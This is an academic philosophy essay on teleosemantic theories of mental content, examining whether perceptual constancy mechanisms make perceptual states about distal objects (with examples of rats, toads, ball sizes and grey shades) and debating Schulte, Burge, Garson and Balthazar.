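Bennett's justification depends partly on us. He says we have reason to look for unity if doing so answers to our interests, gives us one kind of understanding and allows predictions we couldn't otherwise make. He also concedes that each episode, taken separately, has a deeper physical explanation that is preferable, other things being equal. An objector might conclude that the rat really responds to sounds, sights and smells, and that we group these under "snake" because we care about snakes.

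Slater argues that even the idea of a reliable sign depends on interests. Suppose a psychologist trains pigeons to press the doorbells in a neighbourhood. As more pigeons join in, the bell becomes a less reliable sign of a visitor, but at what point does it stop being a sign? Someone who badly wants to buy mascara from a travelling saleswoman may keep answering the door despite many false rings, while her neighbour may stop. If only such interests can settle when the bell stops being a sign, then natural signs aren't the objective basis for content that Dretske wanted.

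In her example, however, the interests belong to the person who uses the sign, so they needn't be an outside observer's. A needless jump uses a little of the rat's energy, while a missed snake may kill it, so the rat does well to respond even to fairly unreliable signs. These consequences determine how unreliable a sign can be before the rat is better off ignoring it, whether or not a biologist is watching.

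Experiments can also distinguish the snake from each single signal without relying on anyone's interests. Silencing the rattle but leaving the snake often doesn't stop R, because the rat can still see or smell the snake. Removing the snake normally stops all three signals, and R stops too. The thermostat offers no such contrast, since breaking any link between the air and the valve stops it from responding to the air. Because of how the rat is built, R still depends on snakes after the loss of any one sense.

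The contrast disappears when we compare the snake with the whole pattern of signals, because the response R can't persist when a pattern that triggers it changes to one that doesn't. Bennett's discussion of prediction is more useful here. Suppose we have watched an animal get food by running, swimming, climbing and killing, and it can now get food only by digging. A mechanism that links one smell to one movement gives us no reason to expect the animal to dig. We do have a reason if we see the earlier episodes as ways of getting food, but only if it is more than a coincidence that they have this in common.

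Bennett names two things that could make it more than a coincidence. Evolution may have kept a collection of separate mechanisms because each helped to feed the animal's ancestors. Or the animal may be able to learn which movements bring it food, in which case we can expect it to use signs and methods we have never seen it use. Either would be enough on its own. An animal might in theory have evolved a large and completely rigid set of responses, although Bennett would bet that none exists. There is also no contradiction in an animal that could learn but hadn't evolved. He concludes that Dennett and Dretske have each described one of two possible foundations.

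The same reasoning applies to the rat's list. Someone who knows only that R follows *sight or sound or smell* can predict R from those signals but can't predict which new signals it will come to follow. Someone who thinks these are all signs of snakes can predict that the rat will learn to jump at a new odour if an experimenter rubs it on snakes, and that it won't if the experimenter rubs it on stones. The result doesn't depend on what the experimenter finds interesting. The variety of signals, combined with learning, is therefore evidence that snakes organise the rat's behaviour.

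It is harder to say whether this makes R *about* snakes. Someone who shares Egan's view of the toad can accept the prediction and explain it causally. Snakes bring the new odour together with the old signals, and the rat's association mechanism links them. But this explanation also has to mention the snake, because the snake is the reason the odour and the old signals arrive together.

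## Seeing size and colour as constant under changing light and distance

The kangaroo rat reaches one brain state through three senses. A single sense can also reach one state from different stimulation, even though the same object affects an eye very differently as its distance or the light changes. A *constancy mechanism* is a perceptual process that gives the same output for the same feature of an object despite these differences. Schulte uses such mechanisms to explain why perception is about objects and not retinal images. His argument, unlike Dretske's, doesn't require the animal to be able to learn.

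### A ball at two distances, and coal in the sun

The angle an object fills in the visual field depends on its width w and its distance d:

θ = 2 arctan (w / 2d).

A 7 cm ball fills about 2 degrees of the visual field at 2 metres and 1 degree at 4 metres. Its image on the retina is half as wide at the greater distance, but the ball doesn't seem to shrink. The angle alone can't explain this, because a 14 cm ball at 4 metres also fills 2 degrees.

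Brightness raises the same problem. The light that reaches the eye from a surface is roughly the light falling on the surface multiplied by the fraction it reflects. Suppose strong sunlight supplies 50,000 units of light and a dim room supplies 200. Coal reflects 5% and white paper 90%:

- coal in the sun: 0.05 × 50,000 = 2,500
- paper in the room: 0.90 × 200 = 180

The coal sends about fourteen times as much light to the eye as the paper does, yet the coal looks black and the paper white. The eye receives only the product of two unknown quantities, and many pairs of values give the same product. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, calls this an inverse projection problem.

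Comparing neighbouring surfaces helps a visual system see colour as constant when the light changes. Outdoors, white paper would send 45,000 units of light to the eye and coal next to it would send 2,500. Indoors, the paper would send 180 units and the coal 10. The coal sends one eighteenth as much light as the paper in both places, so the comparison can give the same result.

According to *perceptual constancy*, the textbook definition of constancy is simply a stable perceptual response. Stability can't be enough here, since a broken light meter stuck at one reading is stable too. The output also has to change when the object's size or colour does.

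Frogs have size constancy too. Early researchers thought a frog's feeding response depended almost entirely on retinal cells that respond to small, dark, moving spots. David Ingle and others later varied the distance of the objects and found that frogs usually ignored small spots on the retina cast by large, distant objects, but responded to large spots cast by small objects close by. Ewert's experiments couldn't show this for toads, because all his bars were at the same distance.

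### Burge's line between perception and sensation

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge claims that constancies separate perception from mere sensory registration. On his view, a sensory state represents something, and so can be accurate or inaccurate, if and only if it comes from a constancy mechanism. Shivering is a typical response that involves only registration. Its function is to indicate that the body's core has become too cold, but it doesn't pick out anything beyond the body.

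Burge accepts that perceptual states have biological functions but denies that functions explain accuracy. Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, traces this partly to Kathleen Akins's work on the senses. Akins argued that the human temperature sense doesn't track temperatures accurately, because it responds to how heat and cold affect the body. Burge thinks usefulness and accuracy are different kinds of success, since an exaggerated response can serve an animal well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* mention two forerunners of Burge's objection to teleosemantics, by Kim Sterelny in 1995 and William Ramsey in 2007.

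Burge argues that constancies fill the gap because they separate facts about the world from facts about how the world is affecting the perceiver. As someone walks around a square table, its image takes many shapes, and a table of some other shape could have produced any one of them. The visual system represents the table as square because its processing favours the causes that are usual in our environment, where tables seldom change shape. Burge calls the laws of this processing formation principles. Nobody has to know or apply them, so they don't reintroduce the inner reader. When the cause is unusual, the same processing gives the wrong result, which is how Burge explains misperception.

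### Whether constancy is enough

Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, draw on Haugeland's work to argue that constancy isn't sufficient for representation. They point out that a mammal can shiver when its core is warm, so shivering can also misindicate. Burge therefore needs a reason why only responses produced by constancy mechanisms count as accurate or inaccurate. The reason can't be that these mechanisms distinguish appearance from reality, because a retinal image is as real as the table that causes it. The image also isn't an appearance in the relevant sense, since even Burge doesn't think it represents anything.

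Adams and Maher also consider whether variation between images could make the difference. A sphere has the same outline from every side, while a cube doesn't, and it would be strange if people could represent cubes but not spheres. But a sphere's image still changes size with distance, and a flat disc seen face-on has the same outline, so the visual system has a problem to solve for spheres as well as cubes, which weakens the example. Still, they are right that Burge has to explain why solving such a problem produces accuracy and not just a very reliable response.

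Adams and Maher's other objection is that a system represents things in its own right only if it can adjust its behaviour when it is inaccurate. A window can't act on someone's claim that it should be shut, whereas a person who thinks he should shut his mouth can do so. A constancy mechanism can't make such adjustments by itself, though it might belong to a larger system that can. Vervet monkeys may be an example, because there is some evidence that adults punish infants for false alarm calls.

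A defender of teleosemantics will find this requirement too strong, since a heart can fail to pump even if it can't repair itself. In *Perceptual representations*, Schulte (2015) agrees with Burge that functions alone would make too many states count as representations. He combines some of Burge's ideas with a theory based on how perceptual states are produced. On his view, constancy limits which states count as representations, and functions set the standard for whether those representations are correct.

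### Constancy that falls short

Adams and Maher also stress that constancy is often incomplete. In experiments Springle describes, people asked what size or shape something looked usually gave answers between its real size or shape and that of its image. When asked about an object's real size instead, they gave the real size or overestimated it.

In 1902 Franz Hillebrand asked people to arrange black cords on a white table so that they looked parallel. They set the cords further apart at the far end, which suggests that equal gaps look smaller with distance. Carl Granrud found that apparent size falls beyond about three metres for both adults and children, and that children learn between the ages of five and ten to allow for this when they judge real size. Springle concludes that full constancy probably comes from judgement, not perception. Gary Hatfield goes further in *On Perceptual Constancy*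 and denies that perception aims at full constancy. *Stability by Degrees* (2021) describes a research tradition in which stability comes in degrees and what people see differs systematically from the physical facts.

Incomplete constancy makes distal content less precise without turning it into content about the retina. Suppose a 7 cm ball at 4 metres looks the same size as a 6.5 cm ball at 2 metres. Moving the 7 cm ball from 2 to 4 metres then halves the width of its retinal image but reduces its apparent width by only about 7%. Balls of slightly different sizes produce the same visual state at different distances, so that state can't mean *exactly 7 cm across*, but it could still mean *roughly 7 cm across*. A toad needs only to tell a worm from a dog, so a rough size may be all the content we have any reason to attribute to its visual state.

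### Schulte's two conditions

Schulte starts from Neander's idea that a perceptual state is about what the visual system has the function of responding to, and adds that a constancy mechanism must produce the state. In an example that Balthazar quotes, an elongated object 1 cm high fills 2 degrees of a toad's view when far away and 32 degrees when very close. These angles correspond to distances of about 29 cm and just under 2 cm. The toad's T5(2) cells normally fire in both cases, although the images are very different.

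Schulte argues that because the object's distance varies, no single type of retinal pattern is present whenever these cells fire normally. The elongated moving object is the only external state that is always present, so it alone qualifies as their normal cause. A normal cause is the kind of cause that produced the cells' firing on the ancestral occasions that gave the visual system its function. This requirement excludes hallucinogens and electrodes, as Stampe's normal conditions did, and it also excludes each particular retinal image.

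As Balthazar points out, the argument depends on whether the toad's ancestors actually used their capacity for constancy. If a population had a working constancy mechanism but its prey always appeared at the same distance in the same light, every successful catch would have followed the same retinal pattern, so that pattern would be a normal cause too. This isn't a serious difficulty for real toads, whose prey appears at many distances.

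An objector can still join the images with "or". The combined condition, *a 2-degree image or a 3-degree image or a 4-degree image*, and so on, is present whenever the cells fire normally. Schulte therefore requires that the content be the state's "most natural (least disjunctive) normal cause", as quoted in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*. One kind of object is less disjunctive than a long list of images, so the cells' firing is about the object. His immediacy condition, which came up in the discussion of the red insect, applies only to causes that are equally natural.

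### Garson's charges and Schulte's reply

Garson accepts the general form of this solution but thinks Dretske had already found a better version. He argues that each single image is ruled out because many different inputs lead to one output. Constancy mechanisms are one way to arrange this, and the rat's combination of sight and sound is another. Dretske's argument covers both, and Schulte gives no further argument for restricting it to constancy within one sense.

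Garson compares the restriction to a dispute about knowledge. One person argues that knowledge requires true belief, because nobody can know what is false or what they don't believe. Another argues on the same grounds that knowledge requires *justified* true belief. The second view may be correct, but those grounds don't support the requirement of justification. Garson anticipates the answer that Schulte is explaining only perception, and replies that a more general theory is better, other things being equal, because it shows what different cases have in common.

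He also calls the naturalness condition ad hoc. He agrees that it gives the right result but thinks Schulte added it only to rule out an unwanted one. Dretske needs no such condition. He relies only on the observation that some animals keep learning new signs, so no fixed list of stimuli gives the content.

In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replies that these criticisms miss their target and that Garson's alternative has two fundamental problems, which he calls the empirical problem and the problem of changing response functions.

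Dretske's answer needs a perceptual state that can acquire new triggers by association, and which states can do this is an empirical question. A rat may learn to flee from a new smell without the smell ever producing the *visual* state that a snake produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that requiring learning seems to exclude the states of innate perceptual systems, which presumably include much of a toad's vision. Schulte's account is therefore more general in one respect, because constancy can give distal content to animals that learn nothing.

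Functions can also change if, as Dretske believed, learning confers them. Once a rat has learned to use a smell, its brain may have acquired the function of responding to that smell, and perhaps also to the longer list that now includes it. Garson's answer to the list relied on the claim that no mechanism shared by the whole species has such a function. He would have to explain why functions acquired by one rat don't count.

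None of this shows that the naturalness condition is well motivated. If Dretske's alternative fails, Schulte needs the condition even more, because nothing else excludes the list of images.

### A formula in place of the list

The objector doesn't need a list, because a visual system that keeps apparent size constant must combine the visual angle with some signal about distance, and the result is itself a fact about the animal's signals.

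Convergence is a simple example of a distance signal. The two eyes turn inwards to look at something close, and the angle between their lines of sight gets smaller as the object moves away. If the eyes are 6.3 cm apart, the figures are:

| Object | Visual angle | Convergence angle | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm ball at 2 metres | 2.0° | 1.8° | 1.11 |
| 7 cm ball at 4 metres | 1.0° | 0.9° | 1.11 |
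| 14 cm ball at 4 metres | 2.0° | 0.9° | 2.22 |

The ratio is the same for the 7 cm ball at both distances because each angle is nearly proportional to one over the distance. The distance therefore cancels out, leaving the width of the ball divided by the distance between the eyes. If a visual system used only these two signals, the objector could say that its state means *the ratio of my visual angle to my convergence angle is 1.11*. This is one condition with no "or" in it, it holds whenever the state occurs normally, and it concerns only the perceiver's eyes.

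The proxy matches the state even when perception goes wrong. Prisms in front of the eyes can make them converge more than the ball's distance requires, which raises the convergence angle and lowers the ratio. The ball then looks too small, but the state still matches the ratio. Real vision also uses shading, texture, overlap and other cues, so the true formula would be far more complicated. But as long as the signals determine the state, some formula fits it exactly.

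Balthazar develops this objection for colour, using an early and simplified theory of how people see shades of grey. According to the theory, the surface that sends the most light to the eye looks white, and other surfaces look darker in proportion. In Balthazar's example, surface A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, while surface B is middle grey and reflects half.

| Situation | Light falling on A and B | Light reaching the eye from A and B | How they look |
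|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | A white, B middle grey |
| Dimmer light | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | A white, B middle grey |
| Uneven light | 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | B white, A grey |

A looks white and is white in both daylight and dimmer light. The two situations share no particular amount of light, as expected from Schulte's argument, but in both the brightest region of the light comes from A. If such situations gave the visual system its function, then *brightest region there* was present on every relevant occasion, just as *white surface there* was, so both are normal causes by Schulte's own test. The uneven light produces an illusion if the content is about colour, but not if it is about brightness.

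People don't see greys in quite this simple way, but Balthazar replies that more realistic theories also estimate a surface's colour from some feature of the incoming light, though a more complex one. The objection therefore doesn't depend on the details of the example.

### Whether naturalness excludes the formula

Schulte can answer that being white or being 7 cm across is a more natural property than being the brightest region or having a certain ratio of angles. But this begs the question if "natural" just means "belonging to an object outside". He needs a sense of the word that doesn't presuppose what the state is about.

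Avoiding disjunctions doesn't rule out the ratio, because the ratio isn't a disjunction. Many pairs of angles give a ratio of 1.11, but an objector can reply that many kinds of object are also 7 cm across. Counting relations doesn't rule it out either. Balthazar notes that philosophers often treat distances in space and time as perfectly natural, although they are relations.

Colours may be relational in any case. Balthazar considers white light striking a coloured object. An electron in one of the object's atoms can absorb a particle of light only if the particle's energy equals the gap between the electron's present level and a vacant higher one. If the gaps are 2.2 and 3.0 electron volts, the object absorbs light of about those energies and reflects the rest, which gives it its colour. An electron at 2 electron volts absorbs visible light if the vacancy is 2 electron volts higher, but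 not if it is 4 electron volts higher. Absorption therefore depends on how the electron's energy compares with another level, much as the brightest region is brightest only in comparison with its neighbours.

One could instead identify the distal property with *reflectance*, a surface's disposition to reflect a certain proportion of light at each wavelength. This is arguably a property of the surface alone. But Balthazar points out that reflectance, like fragility, has many different physical bases. Some surfaces owe it to their electrons, some to the vibration of bonded atoms, and some to fine structures that make light waves interfere with one another. Philosophers disagree about whether a property with such varied bases is natural. If reflectance and the rival feature of the light are equally natural, Schulte's immediacy condition would select the feature of the light, which is worse for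 his position than leaving the matter undecided.

A better test compares what things that share a property can do. Balls 7 cm across all fit through an 8 cm hole and get stuck in a 6 cm one, whether or not anyone is looking. Pairs of eye angles with a ratio of 1.11 have little in common apart from their effect on a visual system that calculates the ratio. The test clearly favours size over the ratio, and it doesn't beg the question, because it doesn't mention content or distance from the brain. It gives a weaker result for colour, because surfaces with the same reflectance may share little except what they do to light. Balthazar's chemistry is therefore a more serious problem for seeing colours than for seeing sizes.

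The test doesn't fully answer Garson, who could accept that size is more natural and still ask why naturalness should determine *content*. A possible reason is that selection explanations normally cite properties with wide effects. Ancestral toads benefited from responding to an animal's size because size affects whether a toad can swallow it. The ratio of two angles mattered to them only because it correlated with size.

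### When the formula has to change

The choice of formula also needs an explanation. Visual angle and convergence could be combined in countless ways, such as by adding or multiplying them, and most would be useless. Dividing visual angle by convergence works because of the geometry relating objects, distances and eyes. Someone who says the state is about the ratio can describe the calculation correctly, but has to mention the sizes of objects to explain why a visual system would perform it.

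Growth strengthens the point because it changes the ratio that a given ball produces. A 7 cm ball gives a ratio of 1.4 for a child whose eyes are 5 cm apart, and 1.11 for an adult whose eyes are 6.3 cm apart. For convergence to remain a good guide to size, the visual system has to change how it uses the ratio as the head grows. If it does, the state corresponds to balls of about 7 cm throughout the person's life, but not to any fixed ratio. This applies Dretske's argument from learning to a single sense and a single pair of cues. An inherited programme of growth could make the adjustment just as learning could, so the argument might extend to toads.

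Such an adjustment would also weaken Adams and Maher's claim that constancy mechanisms can't correct themselves, at least if errors drive the adjustment. A child who reaches for a ball and closes her hand too early has evidence that the ball is larger than it looked. If such failures change how her visual system treats the ratio, the system is adjusting to inaccuracy, though perhaps only because vision is part of a larger system that includes touch and movement.

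The objector can add the adjustment to the formula, so that the content becomes a ratio corrected by whatever internal setting the visual system now uses. The formula still matches the state exactly, but the match is trivial. A formula that includes every signal and setting fits the state because it restates how the system produces it, and such a formula exists for any mechanism whose output depends on its inputs. The state also matches itself exactly, and nobody takes that as a reason to think it is about itself.
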